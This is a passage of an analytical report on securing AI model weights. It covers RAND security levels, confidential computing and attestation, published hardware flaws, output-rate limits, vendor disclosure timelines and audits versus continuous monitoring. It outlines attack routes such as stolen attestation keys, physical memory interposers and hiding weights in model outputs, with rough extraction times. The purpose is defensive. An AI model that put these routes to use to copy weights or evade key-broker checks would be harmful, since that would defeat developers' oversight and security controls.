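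The ratings warrant some caution because the sources are anonymous and the published accounts do not name the assessors. Nobody certifies companies at RAND levels. RAND calls its levels a "rough tool" and writes that they do not represent a standard, so two competent assessors could disagree about a company near the boundary. Some of the experts RAND consulted wanted SL3 to require slightly more security, and others wanted slightly less.

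The basic finding is still credible because Anthropic had conceded much of it. In an August 2026 risk report, the company said its protections were not sufficient against sophisticated insiders or state hackers using advanced methods, and that it did not believe any leading developer's were (Gupta). There was no evidence in December that Chinese hackers had stolen either company's models.

A developer can reach SL3 without confidential computing, which RAND does not ask for until SL4. At SL3, the developer has to keep weights on machines it shares with no other organisation and have two independent layers of security. RAND also warns that strength in one area does not make up for weakness in another. If a developer protects its cloud servers with confidential computing but keeps a less secure copy of the weights elsewhere, a state attacker can steal that copy. A developer that claims "the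 host cannot copy the weights" is therefore describing an SL4 type of protection for one part of the company, which may be at SL3 overall.

The report came two days after the US National Security Agency warned that unspecified discoveries by AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption. US officials added that the risk was not immediate or widespread. Attestation relies on digital signatures, so a serious advance in codebreaking might let someone forge attestation reports without opening a server. Pattern Labs and Anthropic had listed this risk, along with the risk that a thief could steal encrypted weights now and decrypt them years later. Outsiders cannot yet tell whether the discoveries affect the methods attestation uses.

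### RAND's secure inference data centre

In August 2026 RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposed a type of building designed to reach SL5. "Inference" means running a model that someone has already trained. The proposal has three main parts:

- **Partitioning** divides the system into zones with strict rules about what may pass between them, so that a break-in to one zone doesn't open the others.
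- **Data diodes** are hardware links that carry data in only one direction.
- **Formal methods** are mathematical proofs that a design does what its specification requires. RAND would apply them to the most critical components and to the protocols between zones, and would build those components with as few features as possible.

Chip-level isolation assumes an attacker may control everything outside the TEE, and relies on the chip to keep the attacker out. RAND's design also limits how much an attacker can control around the chip. An attacker who stole an attestation key would still have to reach the key broker and get the weights out of the building.

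A server that holds model weights can't be sealed completely, because the model has to send out its answers, but limiting how much data the server sends out can slow theft. One SL3 option in RAND's 2024 guidance lets researchers run any code on the weights, provided that the server sends no more than 400 KB per hour. At that rate, copying out a 1 TB model would take about 285 years. A thief who took only a quarter of the weights and rounded them from 16 bits to four would still need about 18 years.

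A popular chatbot needs a much higher output limit. If it serves 10,000 people at once and sends each of them 50 tokens per second, at about four bytes per token, it sends out 2 MB per second. At that rate, an attacker who could hide weights in all of the answers would extract 1 TB in under six days. Users would notice that, but because a mass-market service has to send out so much data, a limit on output protects it much less than it protects a small, specialised one.

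RAND acknowledges that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make the design unsuitable for general use, and recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A model in such a building probably could not browse the web freely, and its operators could not change the software every week. Fixed software also makes it harder to respond to a disclosure. If the building used AMD processors, its operators would have to bring in new firmware after Fabricked and repeat their checks, although outsiders would have fewer ways to exploit the flaw in the meantime.

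RAND writes that developers can build these data centres today with proven technologies, whereas in 2024 it judged SL5 impossible at the time. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one concerned internet-connected systems built from off-the-shelf products, while the new design gives up much of that connectivity and uses purpose-built parts. But proven components don't guarantee that the whole data centre would withstand a state attacker. RAND recommends detailed design and prototyping as the next steps, so its design is also still a plan.

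### One claim after three disclosures

This section uses the example claim that "an attacker who controls the host cannot copy the weights". The wording is close to NVIDIA's but does not quote any particular developer. The revisions below are this report's own analysis, based on the published attacks, and not findings by the researchers who discovered those attacks.

| | LeftoverLocals | TEE.fail | Fabricked |
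|---|---|---|---|
| Does the claim cover the attacker? | Yes; even an ordinary user of the same GPU could do it | Yes, although Intel and AMD exclude physical attacks | Yes, and AMD's own threat model does too |
| Is the broken part on the weights' path? | Yes, in the GPU's local memory | No, but it protects the key that decrypts them | Yes, in the CVM's memory |
| Is there a fix? | For many products; off by default on AMD cards | No | Firmware for Zen 3, 4 and 5 |
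| Does attestation reveal an unfixed machine? | No | No | Yes, if AMD raised the version number with the fix |
| Did researchers obtain weights? | About 80 MB from a public model | No | No |

LeftoverLocals changes the claim less than one might expect. It affected GPUs running without confidential mode, and on an ordinary server the host can read the weights from the CPU's memory without exploiting any flaw. The claim was therefore already false for those servers. The disclosure showed that even a much weaker attacker could see some of the weights. The developer should have specified the configuration from the start:

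> An attacker who controls the host cannot copy the weights from servers that hold them only in a confidential virtual machine and in whole GPUs in confidential mode.

This version doesn't cover any other servers where the developer runs the same model, so the developer also has to say how many there are. The GPU's attestation report can provide evidence that the new condition is met.

TEE.fail defeats the revised claim. The host includes the server's operator, who could use a stolen attestation key to obtain the decryption key. No patch is coming, so the developer has to exclude some attackers:

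> On those servers, an attacker who controls the host's software but has never had physical access to any server the key broker accepts cannot copy the weights.

The developer can support this condition only if the broker accepts a fixed list of machines and the developer can point to guards, access records and inspections for them. RAND's SL3 guidance includes monthly sweeps for unauthorised devices and guards who do not work for the building's owner. Someone could still fit and remove a device like DDRop between sweeps.

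The claim no longer includes protection against the cloud company as a whole. It also doesn't include protection against the customer in NVIDIA's on-premises design, who may own the building that houses the hardware. NVIDIA's promise of "exclusive control" is weakest in that design.

Fabricked also defeats this second version on AMD servers, because the attacker needs only software. Developers that use only Intel servers can leave the claim as it is. Those with AMD servers can set the broker to require the fixed firmware, but this does not protect weights that a host copied before the fix.

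The developer could simply add "with the Fabricked fix installed", but that would not have lasted long. Seven months later, Mior broke servers that had the fix. A better revision describes the state of public research on a given date:

> As of this date, we know of no published software attack that would let someone who controls the hypervisor and boot firmware copy the weights from a server that has every available fix and recommended setting. This assumes the attacker has never had physical access to any server that the key broker accepts.

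This claim is much weaker than the original, but a reader can learn from it which attackers the developer has excluded, which machines it covers and when to ask again. It also doesn't imply that no attack exists just because none has been published.

### How long others knew

A dated claim can still be wrong on the day the developer makes it, because vendors usually learn of a flaw months before the public does. The intervals below come from the dates in earlier sections. Where no notification date is available, the date of the first fix is the latest the vendor could have learned of the flaw.

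| Flaw | Vendor knew by | Public | Time in private |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPM-FAIL (Intel) | 1 February 2019 | November 2019 | About 9 months |
| ÆPIC Leak | December 2021 | 9 August 2022 | About 8 months |
| LeftoverLocals | September 2023 | 16 January 2024 | 125 days |
| StackWarp | July 2025, first fix | 15 January 2026 | At least 168 days |
| Fabricked | 3 August 2025 | April 2026 | 241 to 270 days |
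| Attested TLS relay | 7 October 2025 | 26 March 2026 | 170 days |
| GPUBreach | 11 November 2025 | 3 April 2026 | 143 days |
| GPUThor | 29 April 2026 | 25 August 2026, the date NVIDIA requested | 118 days |
| Mior | 12 August 2026, date of fix | November 2026 | At least 81 days |

TEE.fail does not fit this table well. Intel had publicly described the underlying weakness in 2021, so developers had less excuse for being surprised by it than by Fabricked.

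These periods begin when researchers told a vendor, not when somebody first found the flaw. RAND expects capable attackers to have several unreported vulnerabilities at any time. For such attackers, the table gives only the minimum time each flaw might have been useful.

### Annual audits and continuous monitoring

Suppose an outside auditor checks the developer's servers once a year. A flaw that stays private for eight months has a two-in-three chance of being private on the day of the audit, and one that stays private for four months has a one-in-three chance. If the flaw is private that day, the auditor will pass a system that the vendor knows is vulnerable. If a flaw becomes public a week after the audit, the developer may not get an outside opinion on it for almost a year.

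A developer can keep its safety case more current by linking each assumption to something it can monitor and deciding in advance how to respond to changes. If AMD publishes new firmware, the broker should start requiring it and the developer should update the date on its claim. If a listed server is missing during an inventory, the broker should reject it. The developer also has to follow research papers and vendors' statements, because some attacks, such as TEE.fail, never get a CVE number.

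Responses to a disclosure need deadlines. At SL3, RAND asks developers to install critical updates, including firmware and microcode, on production systems within seven days and to cut off systems that miss the deadline. A developer that keeps Intel's default grace period of six to eight weeks can accept an unpatched server for five to seven weeks longer than RAND's guidance allows.

Monitoring could also catch some thefts that an annual audit would miss. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging every use of the decryption key. If the developer compares that log with its own record of server starts, a forged request from an attacker's computer may show up as a key release with no matching server start. A malicious cloud company could get around this check by reporting that a real server had crashed and needed to restart, so the developer should investigate repeated restarts.

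Anthropic's risk reports show how regular checks can miss a problem. The company publishes them every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). In August 2026 it disclosed that it had gone eleven months without noticing a gap in its classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests (rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026)). It had to revise an earlier assessment as a result. More frequent reports would not necessarily have caught the gap sooner, because someone first had to think to check whether the filters were on.

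The same report describes contractors who used a stolen API key to reach models outside their assigned work. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that this access stayed open for several weeks, until an outsider tipped off the company in April 2026. Anthropic then contained it within 90 minutes. Nobody took model weights, and neither incident involved a flaw in a chip. The stolen-key incident shows that a company can respond quickly and still depend on someone else to discover the problem.

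Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, supports giving independent evaluators access to companies' internal systems (ProtoThema). Evaluators who work inside a company could be as independent as auditors and check more often. They might notice that a broker had accepted old firmware or that an engineer had switched off confidential mode for a test.

Auditors and monitoring systems can't detect a flaw that only an attacker or a vendor knows about, and they can't reliably detect the theft of an attestation key from a server in someone else's building.
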